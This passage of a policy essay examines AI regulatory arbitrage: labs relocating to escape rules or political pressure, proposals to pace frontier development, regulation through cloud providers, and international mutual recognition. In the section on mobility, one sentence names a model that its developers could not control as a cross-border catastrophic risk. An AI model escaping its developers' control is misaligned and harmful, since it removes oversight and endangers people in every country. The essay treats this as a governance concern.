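A lab might leave a country because of a dispute with its government, as well as to escape strict rules. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measure, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation. In April the Financial Times reported that British officials were trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London.

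The year's debates also included proposals to attract American labs to Austria. A lab there would have more distance from Washington and the protection of European courts. But it would still be subject to the EU's AI Act and depend on chips whose export the United States can restrict. Electricity would also be a problem, because a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours, roughly an eighth of Austria's annual consumption. Austria could more plausibly host a lab's researchers and legal seat than its largest training runs.

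Others have asked whether American restrictions on AI would help Britain. Britain has strong universities, Google DeepMind's headquarters and no general AI law, so some researchers and startups might well move there. But its industrial electricity is expensive, and a rule that binds Google as a company could bind its British subsidiary too. The gain would also depend on Britain keeping laxer rules than the United States. Like the small state in the earlier example, Britain could profit from business that is minor to a larger country, but a catastrophe would harm Britain whether or not it had hosted the lab responsible.

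### What greater mobility would do

The Anthropic dispute supports the argument for mobility. A company that can leave is harder to bully, and the government was pressing Anthropic to drop a moral restriction. Taylor would add that the option to leave protects a company even if it never uses it. However, the same option would help a lab that wanted to avoid safety testing, and that lab would also say it was escaping arbitrary pressure.

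One way to tell whether a lab moved to escape political interference or safety rules is to look at which safety rules it accepts in its new home. A lab that objects only to political interference should be willing to follow equally strict safety rules there. If it looks for a place with none, it probably wanted to escape the safety rules too.

Ordinary harms from AI, such as unfair hiring decisions, mostly fall on people where the AI is used, and governments there can regulate it. But a model that helped someone start a pandemic, or that its developers could not control, could harm people in any country, however strict its rules were, as the escaped disease could in the earlier example.

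The immobility of data centres gives some protection here. The laboratory in that example could ask a hundred states, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly saying yes, and was almost certain to find one that did. If only three states can host frontier training, and they judge independently, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent. Each new country with enough chips and power is another place a determined developer could ask. Better training methods have a similar effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips.

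Staff mobility has a more mixed effect. Researchers who can easily find another job are freer to object when their lab takes a risk. But if everyone who worries about safety leaves, the lab still has its data centre but no internal critics. Their departure does the most good when they are hard to replace.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories spoke up instead of leaving, and by asking for an international effort they recognised that if one country slowed down, developers elsewhere could continue.

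In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, admit outside testers, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A law like this would bind labs within reach of the American government, so its effect depends on how far ahead they are. Suppose an American lab leads the best foreign developer by 180 days and has to wait once per generation of models. If the foreign developer doesn't wait, 90-day waits use up the lead in two generations, and 60-day waits in three. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers who are behind learn from those in front and would slow down somewhat too. But a law that worked for one generation might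 be politically impossible to keep by the third.

Moving abroad to escape the law would be difficult for an American frontier lab. It would need a new supply of computing power, and the United States can restrict exports of the best chips. The government could also try to control exports of model weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. A foreign competitor that was never under American control is a greater danger to a pacing law than an American lab moving abroad.

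A single company can do even less by slowing down while others carry on. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security.

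David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would benefit the companies it is meant to restrain. Large labs can afford testers and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. That is a good reason to apply the rules only to AI systems above a high level of capability, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

### Regulating through cloud providers

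If training depends on large data centres, a state can regulate developers through the companies that own those centres. Heim and colleagues propose requiring these companies to secure models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering.

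Enforcing AI rules through computing providers targets the least mobile part of AI development. A developer can change its legal seat in a week, but it still has to run its training somewhere. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing power it has used. Without seeing the customer's code and data, providers can't tell what data the model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Providers could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a ban on training with stolen photographs.

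Companies that own their data centres, such as xAI, are a problem because they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use as well, but the government would then need its own inspectors. A developer might also split a training run among several providers to stay below the reporting threshold. The plan was based partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it would need a new legal basis in the United States.

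Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, since otherwise developers could move to places with less oversight. But it could work without every country if the few that make the chips or host most of the large data centres agreed to refuse supply to anyone who didn't join, much as Nordhaus's climate club would put tariffs on outsiders. That would give those countries a lot of power over everyone else, including the ability to deny computing to a lab that had fled political pressure.

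### Recognition, clubs and isolation

Countries could also try to make their rules compatible. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move to another. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and instead wants countries to recognise each other's certificates for core safety standards. He also wants them to let a model into their markets only if it has a "governance passport", an auditable record of how its developer trained, tested and monitored it.

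Mutual recognition would save companies from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, which would help small companies most. But it could also create a new form of arbitrage. If every country accepts every other's certificates, developers will go to the easiest certifier, just as some shipowners register their ships in countries with lax rules. AI regulators would need the right to retest models and reject certificates from careless certifiers, much as port authorities inspect foreign ships.

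*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) is less hopeful. It argues that governments face a trade-off. If they leave gaps between their rules, companies will exploit the gaps, but if each government closes them in its own way, companies face different rules in every market. Countries with similar interests may form clubs to avoid both problems. But the paper predicts strong pressure towards isolationism, because the stakes are so high and countries' interests differ so widely.

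Events in 2026 gave that forecast some support. China blocked the sale of a company that had already moved to Singapore, and the US government intervened to protect xAI from a lawsuit under federal pollution law. If more governments treat AI companies as national assets, fewer companies will be able to escape rules by moving. But those governments may also be reluctant to restrain the companies they protect.
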